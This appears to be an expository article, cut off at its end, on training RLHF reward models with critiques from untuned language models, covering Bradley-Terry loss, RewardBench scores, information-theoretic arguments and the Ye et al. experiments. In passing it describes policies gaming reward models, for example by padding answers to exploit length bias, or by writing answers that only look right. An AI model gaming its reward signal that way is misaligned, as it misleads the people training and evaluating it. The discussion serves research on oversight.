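# Critiques from untuned language models as training signals for reward models

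## Reward models, critiques and untuned critics

A reward model is a neural network that predicts which of two answers to a prompt people would prefer. Developers train it on human choices and then use its scores to train a language model. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as now one part of a larger set of training methods. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can use the check as the reward. Reward models remain the main tool for qualities that are hard to specify, such as style and helpfulness.

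A human choice between two answers carries little information because it records which answer won but not why. A critique is a written assessment of an answer's strengths and faults, so it supplies reasons, and language models can write critiques in bulk. Many of the critics in this research are untuned, which means they have had ordinary chat training but no training for critique or reward modelling. The question is whether their critiques improve reward models.

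One reason to consider critiques from untuned language models is cost. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, rates human feedback as high in quality but expensive and hard to extend to new tasks. Another reason is that reward models tend to pick up surface features. A model trained only on verdicts can learn to predict them from any feature that correlates with winning, and length is the best-known example. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists length bias among the persistent failures of reward design. A critique that points to a wrong step in a proof might teach the reward model to use something better than length, but it might also pass on the critic's biases.

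### From preference pairs to a policy

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label marking the preferred one. The standard method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and each ranking yielded several pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

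The reward model starts as a language model whose output layer gives way to one that produces a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*), for prompt *x* and answer *y*. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns two such scores into a probability that people prefer the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

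The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the human's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

If the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the other 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the probability of the human's choice is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17, so training adjusts the model more for pairs it gets wrong. Adding 5 to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss, because both depend only on the difference, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself.

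Some datasets also record how much better the preferred answer was. Meta used this information for Llama 2, its 2023 model, by subtracting a margin from the score difference. A margin of 0.5 would raise the loss in the example from 0.37 to 0.55, so the reward model would have to separate the two answers further. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team dropped the margin because its benefit shrank with scale. Critiques are also meant to get more than one bit out of a comparison, so this is a modest warning that richer labels do not automatically produce a better reward model.

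The finished reward model then trains the policy, which is the language model that developers want to improve. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this step. It also subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy π departs from the model it started as:

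$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Pan and colleagues point out that a policy in training moves towards answers unlike any in the reward model's data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. If it scores long answers slightly higher, the policy can then learn to pad every answer.

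Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The β log-ratio above replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula.

Best-of-N needs no further training. It samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tried it with a 13-billion-parameter chat model, using GPT-4 to compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Single answers won 76.5% of comparisons, the higher-scoring of two won 84.6%, and the highest-scoring of 16 won 91.5%.

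### How researchers score reward models

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. The practical ceiling depends on the test. Disagreement among annotators keeps it between 60 and 70% on older sets of crowdsourced preferences, according to *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024).

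RewardBench was their way round the problem. Its 2,985 pairs mostly have a checkable reason why one answer is better, such as a bug or a false statement. They fall into four categories:

| Category | Pairs | What the pairs test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Telling a thorough answer from a plainly weaker one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Trick questions and subtly different instructions, often with a worse answer that looks good |
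| Safety | 740 | Refusing dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones that sound similar |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code against buggy code, and correct mathematics against incorrect |

The original RewardBench leaderboard added older preference sets as a fifth component, at half weight. A "RewardBench score" can therefore be an average over four parts or five, so scores from different papers may not be directly comparable.

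*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Models score about 20 points lower than on the first version. The critique experiments of 2024 were done before this test existed.

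Malik and colleagues also checked whether a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts its usefulness. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results well. It predicted PPO results less reliably, because a reward model built on a different model family from the policy could give poor results despite a high benchmark score. If a critique method raises pairwise accuracy, it therefore helps with scoring, but this is only indirect evidence that it would produce a better policy.

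All of this describes a scalar reward model, which outputs only a number. A generative reward model writes an assessment and states its verdict in words. The simplest kind is a chat model with a suitable prompt. In a widely copied example that Lambert reprints, the model compares two answers, briefly explains its judgment and ends with a letter indicating the winner or a tie. Wu adds a semi-scalar type, which produces both a critique and a number. PPO and best-of-N can use numbers directly, while text is easier for a person to inspect but must be processed before some algorithms can use it.

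Reward models that give their judgments in words can also be biased by surface features, such as the order of the answers. SteamSHP, an early reward model, reads both answers together and names the better one. Cui and colleagues ran it on human preference data from Anthropic, and its accuracy was 72.0% when the preferred answer came first and 38.8% when it came second.

### Where the critiques came from

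Model-written critiques were first used in oversight to help human readers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) worried that people who judge answers miss flaws, and that a model trained on their judgements would learn to write answers that merely look right. They fine-tuned OpenAI models on human labelers' critiques of summaries, each covering one aspect of a text. Other labelers then looked for flaws in summaries, and those given eight model-written critiques reported about 50% more flaws than those without.

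Labelers might report more flaws only because they accept critiques too readily, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Labelers assisted by critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted labelers. The share of reported flaws that the summary's author accepted as valid barely changed, from 73% to 71%. This is good evidence that critiques can help people notice flaws they would have missed. However, it covers only one task and human readers, and a reward model may not use critiques in the same way.

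As an untuned baseline, Saunders and colleagues prompted an InstructGPT-style model that had never trained on the critique task. Labelers found its critiques helpful less often than those of the fine-tuned critic, which in turn fell well short of human ones, but the researchers still called the baseline surprisingly helpful. They also found that models were better at detecting flawed answers than at describing the flaws, with no clear sign that the gap narrowed in larger models. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI's public summary, reports the more hopeful but compatible finding that scale improved critique-writing more than summary-writing. If the gap persists in today's much stronger models, a critique contains less information than the model that wrote it could have used to score the answer directly.

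UltraFeedback is a dataset of model answers with ratings and critiques written by GPT-4. Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 instructions, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and used GPT-4 to annotate all 255,864 answers in two separate passes. In one pass, GPT-4 saw the four answers together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a rationale. In the other, it saw a single answer and wrote a critique. For the critiques, Cui and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to act as a teacher, describing weaknesses and suggesting improvements without giving away a correct answer, and to finish with an overall score from 1 to 10. Later work reused this prompt, including the experiments in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024).

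As a critic, GPT-4 agreed with individual human judges 59.7% of the time on 400 pairs, with ties allowed and chance agreement at 33%. This was slightly more often than the judges agreed with each other. GPT-4 did worse on reasoning. When an expert worked out the correct answers and used them to judge the responses, the expert's verdicts closely matched the human judges', while GPT-4's differed from both. A critic of that generation was therefore about as good as one more annotator on matters of taste, but weaker where an answer could be wrong.

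### What "untuned" means

An untuned critic has usually had some fine-tuning, but none aimed at criticism. GPT-4 and the InstructGPT baseline, for example, had both been through instruction and preference training, so they had already learned something about what people like. Neither had a stage of fine-tuning on critiques or reward modeling. Outsiders can't fully verify this for closed models, since a developer may have mixed examples of criticism into general chat training without announcing it.

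Three related terms differ in meaning from "untuned critic". A frozen critic is a model whose weights stay fixed during an experiment, though it may have been fine-tuned beforehand. In self-critique, a model criticises its own output, or output of the kind it produces itself. The critics of Saunders and colleagues did this after extensive critique training, but a chat model can also do it with only a prompt. A fine-tuned critic has learned from examples of critiques, or from rewards for good ones, and is the natural comparison for an untuned critic.

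Cui and colleagues ran an early version of that comparison. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on their 255,864 critiques to make a critic called UltraCM, then had GPT-4 grade critiques from several models on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Critic | Training for critique | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | None known | 6.17 |
| UltraCM-13B | GPT-4's critiques | 5.92 |
| SelFee-13B | Critique data | 5.41 |
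| WizardLM-13B | None known | 5.40 |
| Vicuna-13B | None known | 5.28 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | None known | 5.03 |
| Shepherd-13B (community copy) | Critique data | 3.23 |

UltraCM scored at least half a point higher than untuned models of its size, but the untuned gpt-3.5-turbo scored highest. General ability could evidently make up for a lack of critique training, and poor critique training was worse than none. The grades may favor UltraCM because it was trained to imitate GPT-4, which was also the grader. They also measure only how good a critique seems to GPT-4, not whether it helps a reward model.

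### Four routes into training

A reward model can take a critic's written critique of each answer as input, along with the prompt and the answer. The loss keeps its Bradley-Terry form, with *r*(*x*, *y*, *c*) in place of *r*(*x*, *y*). Ye and colleagues used this method. The critic is still needed after training, however, because every new answer needs a critique before it can be scored. The PPO run in *UltraFeedback* sampled 512 answers in each of 80 rounds, about 41,000 in all. At that dataset's average of 143 tokens per critique, a critic would have had to write nearly six million tokens for one small run.

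Alternatively, the reward model can learn to write the critiques. An untuned critic supplies examples, and the training loss gains a second term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

The text term is the ordinary language-modelling loss on the words of the critique, and λ sets its weight. Once trained, the reward model writes its own critique and then scores the answer, so the original critic is no longer needed. The reward model may also learn to repeat the critic's mistakes.

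The same sum of losses works in preference optimisation. A model trains on preference pairs with DPO or a similar method, and the text loss also trains it to write a reason for the preference. This model can be the policy itself, in which case there may be no separate reward model.

On the remaining route, the critic writes an assessment and reaches a verdict, and training uses that verdict as a label or score. The AI-feedback stage of Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from Anthropic, belongs here in a broad sense, since a model's judgements replace human labels. *Text2Grad* (2025), a newer variant, keeps some of the critique's detail. It prompts a model to write a one-paragraph critique of each UltraFeedback answer and to quote the exact phrases that were strongest and weakest, which ties the praise or blame to particular words.

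*UltraFeedback* contains a small test of this last route. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the averaged ratings for the four qualities and another on the overall score at the end of each critique, mixing the same human preference data into both. Average accuracy on four human preference sets was 71.0% with the ratings and 69.9% with the critique scores. Most of the difference came from one set, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, with 65.2% for the ratings and 62.0% for the critique scores. GPT-4 wrote text alongside the scores in both cases, so the result does not isolate the value of a critique. The researchers suspected that the ratings did better because separate ratings are more precise than a single overall number, and because a judge applies a steadier standard when it sees four answers side by side than when it sees them one at a time.

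## Theory: what a critique can add to a preference label

An untuned critic usually reads a prompt and one or both answers without knowing which answer the annotator chose. Its critique can draw only on that text and its own weights. The reward model already has the prompt and the answers, so it is not obvious how the critique could help predict the annotator's choice.

Information theory makes the puzzle exact. Let *S* stand for the prompt and the two answers, *R* for the critique, and *Z* for the label, which is 1 if the annotator preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise. The entropy *H*(*Z*|*S*) measures how uncertain the label remains for an ideal predictor that knows *S*. If annotators split 50–50 over a pair, one bit of uncertainty remains. If 70% of them prefer the first answer, 0.88 bits remain. The conditional mutual information is the amount by which the critique reduces this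 uncertainty:

$$I(Z;R \mid S) = H(Z \mid S) - H(Z \mid S,R)$$

A frozen critic produces *R* from *S* and from the random numbers it uses to sample words. Those random numbers have nothing to do with the annotator. For a given *S*, the critic is therefore equally likely to write a particular critique whichever answer the annotator chose, so *P*(*R*|*S*,*Z*) = *P*(*R*|*S*). Bayes' rule then gives

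$$P(Z \mid S,R) = \frac{P(R \mid S,Z)\,P(Z \mid S)}{P(R \mid S)} = P(Z \mid S)$$

The critique does not change the probabilities of the label, so the two entropies are equal and *I*(*Z*;*R*|*S*) = 0, however capable the critic is.

The argument fails if the label leaks into the critique. This might happen if the critic memorised a public preference dataset during training. It can also happen in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 wrote ratings and rationales in the same pass, so a rationale can reveal something about its rating that the answers don't.

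Without a leak, the result holds, but it applies to a predictor with unlimited computation that already knows how likely people are to prefer each answer. A real reward model has limited computation and has to learn people's preferences from a finite number of examples.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the ideal predictor with the best one in a limited family, 𝒱. Here 𝒱 could be all reward models of a certain size and design. The remaining uncertainty becomes the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

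$$H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid S) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(Z \mid S)\big]$$

For a reward model, this is the Bradley-Terry loss at its best possible value. If 𝒱 contains every possible function, the definition reduces to ordinary entropy. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the idea to information beyond a baseline, which is the quantity that matters for critiques:

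$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Z \mid S) = H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid S) - H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid S,R)$$

Usable information can be positive even when *I*(*Z*;*R*|*S*) is zero. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computation, anyone could decrypt it, so the encrypted and plain versions carry the same information about the message's topic in the ordinary sense. A language model can predict the topic only from the plain version, so decryption creates usable information. A critique that points out the wrong step in a long proof would do the same for a reward model.

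Researchers can also estimate usable information by training one reward model with critiques and one without, then subtracting the first model's loss on new pairs from the second's. Xu and colleagues proved that the error of such an estimate typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, though it is larger for richer families of models. Hewitt and colleagues point out that the definition ignores how many examples a model needs to learn from. A critique that only reduced the number of examples needed would have no usable information in this sense, even though it would save money.

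A critique can add usable information through extra computation. A scalar reward model scores an answer in a single pass through its layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth and numerical precision can solve only a narrow class of problems in one pass. If it writes *T* intermediate tokens first, it can solve any problem that a logic circuit with *T* gates can. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length, the model is still limited to that narrow class. A critic that works through a program line by line can therefore give the reward model a conclusion that it could not have reached in one pass.

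Earlier constructions needed on the order of *t*² tokens for a transformer to carry out *t* steps of an ordinary algorithm. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to roughly *t* times a power of a logarithm, for some variants of the transformer. These results show what a transformer with suitable weights could compute, but not that a chat model prompted for a critique actually does the checking.

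The other source is knowledge. Suppose an answer gives the wrong year for a treaty. A small reward model may not know the right year, but a larger critic can supply it. The ideal predictor would already know the year, so this critique also adds zero information in the ordinary sense. Self-generated critiques have less to offer than critiques from a stronger model because the critic and the reward model start with the same knowledge. The main gain then has to come from computation or from recalling facts that a single pass would miss.

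Training on critiques, rather than reading them, raises a similar puzzle about synthetic data. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point to AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone, even though classical theory implies that it learned almost nothing. They propose a measure, epiplexity, of the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data, and show that computation can increase it. They caution that more structure doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task. The learnable structure in critiques includes the critic's habitual phrases and prejudices.

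*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) gives a more optimistic result, proving that learning from rich language feedback can be exponentially faster than learning from rewards. For example, a learner trying to find a 20-digit binary code may need about a million guesses if it hears only "wrong", but at most two if it hears which digits are wrong. But this feedback has to come from a source that knows the code, and an untuned critic often doesn't know the right answer.

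### Critics that know the label

In some experiments, researchers tell the critic which answer won and ask it to explain why. The critique can then contain information about the label that the answers lack, so the zero result no longer applies. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, analysed this case by reducing each critique, or "rationale", to the answer it favors. β is the probability that it favors the annotator's choice. The last column below gives the information for a pair on which 70% of annotators prefer the first answer.

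| Regime | β | *I*(*Z*;*R*\|*S*) | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Moderately informative | Between 0.5 and 1 | Rises with β | 0.24 bits at β = 0.8 |
| Maximally informative | 1 | *H*(*Z*\|*S*), all remaining uncertainty | 0.88 bits |

The model assumes that β is the same whichever answer won. For a critic without access to the label, this is possible only if β is 0.5. Even an excellent untuned critic therefore falls into the uninformative regime, so the analysis can't explain any benefit from its critiques.

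A critique can reach the maximally informative regime without giving a reason, as "The first answer is better" does whenever the first answer won. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) call such text vacuous in *REV*. One of their examples answers a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh by stating that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. Because two earlier measures of rationale quality gave vacuous text high scores, Chen and colleagues designed one that counts only what a rationale adds to a restatement of the question and label. *RORA* (2024) addresses the same problem by identifying the part of a rationale that leaks the label and making the evaluating model unlearn it.

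Just and colleagues also argue that rationales reduce the number of preference pairs a model needs. Their theorem has three conditions:

- *H*(*Z*|*R*) ≤ η₂, so the rationale nearly determines the label.
- *H*(*R*|*Z*) ≤ η₁, so the rationale contains little besides the label.
- *I*(θ;*S*|*Z*,*R*) ≤ δ, so the trained model θ absorbs little from the prompt and answers beyond what the label and rationale already provide.

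The theorem bounds the generalisation error, which is the gap between a model's loss on its training data and on new data. With *n* pairs and a constant σ that reflects how much the loss varies, the bounds with and without rationales are

$$\text{gap}_{\text{with}} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{2\sigma^2}{n}\big(I(\theta_{\text{with}};Z) + \delta + \eta_1\big)}, \qquad \text{gap}_{\text{without}} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{2\sigma^2}{n}\big(I(\theta_{\text{without}};Z) + I(\theta_{\text{without}};S \mid Z)\big)}$$

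If both models learn the same amount about the labels, the bound is lower with rationales whenever δ + η₁ is less than *I*(θ<sub>without</sub>;*S*|*Z*). The idea is plausible because a stated reason gives the model something better than length to learn from.

The conditions are much harder to accept. The label is a single bit, so a small η₁ would mean that nearly all rationales for the same label are alike. Useful critiques mention particular bugs or false claims, which makes *H*(*R*|*Z*) large. A second problem is that η₁ has to cover all *n* rationales together, because the proof uses the information the model takes from the whole training set. For independent pairs, the combined entropy of the rationales is *n* times that of one rationale. This cancels the division by *n*, so that part of the bound doesn't shrink as the training set grows.

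Just and colleagues call their justification of the third condition partial. They argue that a model could predict well without drawing much from the answers, but training might still lead it to do so. Even if all the conditions held, a lower upper bound on the error would not prove that the error is lower.

The main obstacle to applying the theorem is that its model needs a rationale as input for every prediction. Nobody has labelled the new answers that a policy generates, so they have no label-based rationales. A critic that doesn't know the label could supply a substitute, but the reward model would have learned to rely on rationales that were nearly always right. Just and colleagues avoid this problem in their training experiments by having the model learn to write the rationales itself, which differs from the setup in their theorem.

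*RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does the same with a reward model for generated images. A 32-billion-parameter teacher writes rationales with the human label as a hint. The teacher then has to recover the label from each rationale without the hint, and about 72% of the rationales pass. An 8-billion-parameter student then learns to write these rationales without seeing the label. On one image-editing benchmark, the student agreed with people 80.1% of the time, compared with 76.3% for the teacher and 62.8% for a student trained on the teacher's output without this procedure. The human labels evidently helped, since the student outperformed its teacher. The result is weaker evidence about the value of the written reasons, because the teacher has to name a winner on every criterion, and a rationale can pass the filter on those verdicts alone.

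### Critiques as a latent variable

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, offer another formal account. Their method, Critic-RM, treats critiques as latent variables, meaning unobserved steps between the answers and the preference. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are critiques of answers *y*₁ and *y*₂, then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{c_1,c_2} P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x,c_1,c_2)\; p^*(c_1 \mid x,y_1)\; p^*(c_2 \mid x,y_2)$$

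Here *p*\* is an "oracle" distribution of good critiques, and the formula averages the reward model's prediction over critiques drawn from it. If the reward model also reads the answers, the same equation holds for any critic that doesn't know the label, including one that writes random words. The equation therefore can't show that critiques help. Critiques help only if they make the preference easier to learn.

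Replacing the oracle with a real critic *q* gives an upper bound on the loss, with one part for predicting preferences from critiques and another for the distance between *q* and *p*\*. This justifies training on both preferences and text, but the text should be sampled from *p*\*, which isn't possible. Yu and colleagues instead sample critiques from the model itself, keep those that agree with the human label, and treat them as the oracle's. This assumes that an untuned model sometimes writes good critiques and that agreement with the label identifies them, but a critique can agree with the label for a bad reason. Because the filter uses the label, the critiques in training are also more reliable than those the model will write for new, unlabeled answers.

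Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, replaced the oracle with a critic that never sees the label. They worried that a critic that saw it would invent justifications for whichever answer won. Training rewards the critic for how well a scalar reward model predicts the human ranking after reading its text, which amounts to training it to produce usable information. On test data similar to the training data, the scalar reward model's average loss was 1.175 without the text and 1.031 with it, but on safety prompts the loss rose from 0.109 to 0.199. Extra text can't in theory raise the lowest achievable loss, since the reward model can ignore it, but training doesn't always find the best model, so critiques can do harm. This critic was trained, so the gain doesn't carry over to an untuned critic that works from a prompt alone.

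### Why a second opinion may not raise accuracy

Even a critic that is better than the reward model may add less than expected. Suppose a reward model is right on 70% of pairs and a critic on 75%, with independent errors. Both are right on 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of pairs and both are wrong on 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5%, so they agree on 60%. When they agree, they are right 87.5% of the time.

The other 40% of pairs still need a decision. The critic is right on 56.25% of those, so the best policy is to follow the critic. Overall accuracy is then 52.5% + 22.5% = 75%, the same as when the reward model is ignored. Adding the reward model's verdict does improve the estimate of how likely each decision is to be right, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure. The average loss falls from 0.56 for the critic alone to 0.50 for the combination.

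Suppose the wording of a critique indicates how reliable it is. On half the pairs the critic points to a definite error and is right 95% of the time, while on the other half it hedges and is right 55% of the time. Its average accuracy is still 75%, but the reward model can now follow the critic on the first half and its own judgement, which is right 70% of the time, on the second. This raises accuracy to 82.5%. Specific claims can have the same effect. If a critique mentions a division by zero in line 4, the reward model can check whether line 4 contains one.

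Accuracy therefore rises above the critic's own level only if the critiques convey degrees of confidence or specific facts. The example assumes that the reward model is equally sure of every pair. Real reward models are surer of some pairs than others, so even a bare verdict can help where they are unsure. But models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so combining them helps less. An experiment that adds critiques to a reward model should therefore include a version that adds only the critic's verdict, because otherwise an improvement due to the verdict may be attributed to the rest of the critique.

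## Experiments that give the reward model an untuned critic's text

The most direct test of an untuned critic is to attach its critiques to the answers, train a reward model on the combined text, and compare it with a reward model that sees only the answers. A reward model that reads critiques this way is called critique-conditioned. Ye and colleagues, from Cohere and the University of Oxford, ran this comparison in 2024.

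### How the experiment worked

The training data consisted of 5,000 preference pairs from conversations between users and a chatbot. Each pair had one annotator, who chose the better answer and recorded how much better it was. Most preferences were weak, with 86.6% of the chosen answers rated slightly better, 12.6% better and 0.8% significantly better.

Six chat models wrote critiques: Meta's LLaMA2-7B-Chat and LLaMA2-70B-Chat, Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, Cohere's Command R (35 billion parameters) and Command R+ (103 billion), and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The prompt, lightly changed from the one in *UltraFeedback*, contained instructions to write one short paragraph on whether the answer was helpful and correct. It omitted the original's request for an overall score, so the reward model received prose without a rating. The critic received one answer at a time, without the label.

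In one test pair, a user wants a card game for a birthday party. The preferred answer recommends Cards Against Humanity, and the other suggests a scavenger hunt and a limbo competition. The critic's text described the first answer as helpful but included a warning that the game contains potentially offensive material. The main criticism of the second was that the user had asked for a card game. The reward model scored the preferred answer 0.57 and the other 0.23.

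Ye and colleagues placed each critique after its answer, with a short template explaining what the critique was for. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with a margin *m*, as in Llama 2:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{preferred}},c_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}},c_{\text{rejected}}) - m\big)$$

The baseline was a plain reward model trained with the same loss but no critiques. Each model trained for one pass through the data, in 155 steps of 32 pairs, because longer training led to overfitting.

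The test sets were RewardBench and PandaLM, which has 762 pairs labeled by three people. The critic that wrote the training critiques also wrote one for every test answer, about 7,500 in all.

The reward models started from three language models. LLaMA2-7B and Command 35B are base models, with no chat training. Command R is Command 35B after fine-tuning that included a large amount of preference data. Comparing the two Command models gives some idea of how critiques affect a model that has already learned a lot about what people prefer.

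### Large gains on base models, little or none on a tuned one

The table gives the unweighted average of the four RewardBench categories, in percent.

| Critic | LLaMA2-7B base | Command 35B base | Command R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 56.5 | 69.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 47.0 | 57.3 | 61.2 |
| Command R | 51.6 | 59.2 | 65.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 53.9 | 57.6 | 61.9 |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 52.9 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
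| Command R+ | 54.7 | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.0 | 68.0 | 70.4 |

GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised the average by 8.3 points on LLaMA2-7B and by 11.5 points on the Command 35B base. On Command R they added 0.9 points, and the other five critics lowered the average by roughly 4 to 8 points.

Ye and colleagues report increases on the base models of 0.16 and 0.14 for GPT-4 Turbo, which would be 16 and 14 points, but the gains in their own table of accuracies are smaller. Even with each category weighted by its number of pairs, the gain is about 12 points on both models. The discrepancy remains in the version published in April 2025. Yu and colleagues, comparing the best result with their own method, list it as 70.4, the same as the unweighted average here.

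Whether GPT-4 Turbo's critiques helped Command R also depends on how the categories are weighted. Weighting them by size turns the gain of 0.9 points into a loss of 0.6. Either difference could be chance, since each average has a standard error of about 0.9 points with this many test pairs. Variation between training runs would add to this uncertainty, and Ye and colleagues report no repeated runs. The gains on the base models are much too large to come from the choice of test pairs.

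Accuracy by category gives a less tidy picture:

| Starting model | Critic | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B base | None | 20.1 | 64.3 | 60.0 | 54.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B base | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 56.7 | 49.3 | 38.8 | 43.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B base | Command R+ | 19.3 | 69.5 | 60.3 | 69.9 |
| LLaMA2-7B base | GPT-4 Turbo | 24.5 | 70.0 | 62.7 | 75.0 |
| Command 35B base | None | 24.9 | 69.3 | 60.0 | 71.8 |
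| Command 35B base | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 26.8 | 69.5 | 59.1 | 73.9 |
| Command 35B base | Command R+ | 30.7 | 71.5 | 61.8 | 81.4 |
| Command 35B base | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.3 | 79.6 | 68.8 | 85.3 |
| Command R | None | 38.6 | 73.9 | 75.1 | 90.3 |
| Command R | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 33.5 | 71.7 | 65.0 | 74.5 |
| Command R | Command R+ | 30.7 | 77.0 | 64.1 | 72.8 |
| Command R | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.0 | 82.5 | 74.1 | 87.1 |

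For the base models, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques produced the largest gains in Reasoning on LLaMA2-7B (20 points) and in Reasoning and Chat on Command 35B (about 13 points each). The gains in Reasoning fit the theory that a critic can supply computation or knowledge that a weak reward model lacks. Command R scored 90% on Reasoning without critiques, and GPT-4 Turbo's critiques lowered that score by 3 points.

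The plain baseline scored 20% on Chat, far below chance, which suggests it had learned something systematically wrong. Reversing its scores would give 80%. The same model scored 64% on Chat Hard. A reward model that favored plainer or shorter answers would produce this pattern, because the more thorough answer usually wins in Chat, while the more impressive-looking one often loses in Chat Hard. Ye and colleagues don't test this explanation, but if it is right, the baseline had picked up a surface feature of a small dataset.

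LLaMA2-7B-Chat was the weakest critic, and its critiques lowered the LLaMA2-7B reward model's average from 49.7% to 47.0%. Chat accuracy rose from 20% to 57%, but accuracy in the other three categories fell below 50%. On the Command 35B base, the same critic raised the average by 0.8 points, so the drop on the smaller model may have come partly from unstable training. Ye and colleagues found the smaller model sensitive to training settings and tried three learning rates on a separate set of 195 pairs. They describe this search only for runs with critiques, so the baseline without critiques may have had less tuning.

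On Command R, five of the six critics reduced Safety accuracy from 75% to between 63% and 65%, possibly because they were prompted to assess helpfulness and correctness but not harm. A critic following that prompt could mark down a proper refusal as unhelpful. Using a stronger critic did not reliably prevent a loss in accuracy. Critiques from Command R+ produced the lowest average on this starting model, mostly because Reasoning fell by 18 points. When Command R itself wrote the critiques, the average fell from 69.5% to 65.8%.

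These losses must come from training. 155 steps may have been too few for the reward model to learn which remarks are reliable. Or fine-tuning on text full of unfamiliar critiques may have damaged what Command R had already learned about preferences.

PandaLM is a closer test of agreement with people, and its results are less favorable to critiques. Without critiques, the reward model scored 25.1% on LLaMA2-7B, 36.8% on the Command 35B base and 63.4% on Command R, the highest PandaLM score with or without critiques. All six critics raised accuracy on the base models, but to 50.7% at most, about the same as guessing. On Command R, all six lowered it to between 51.3% and 54.7%, with the lowest score coming from GPT-4 Turbo, the best critic on RewardBench.

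### The claim that a critique is worth 40 preference pairs

The best-known claim from this experiment is that a high-quality critique is worth roughly 40 preference pairs. Ye and colleagues trained reward models without critiques on up to 200,000 pairs, starting from the 35B base model, and compared them with critique-conditioned models trained on 5,000 pairs. With GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, a model trained on 5,000 pairs scored higher on RewardBench than one trained on 200,000 pairs without critiques. They derived the figure of 40 from the ratio of the two dataset sizes.

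Each pair has two critiques, one for each answer, so the number per critique is half that. The paper's conclusion uses a more accurate wording, in which a pair with critiques is worth 40 without. The exchange rate is also much lower for the other critics:

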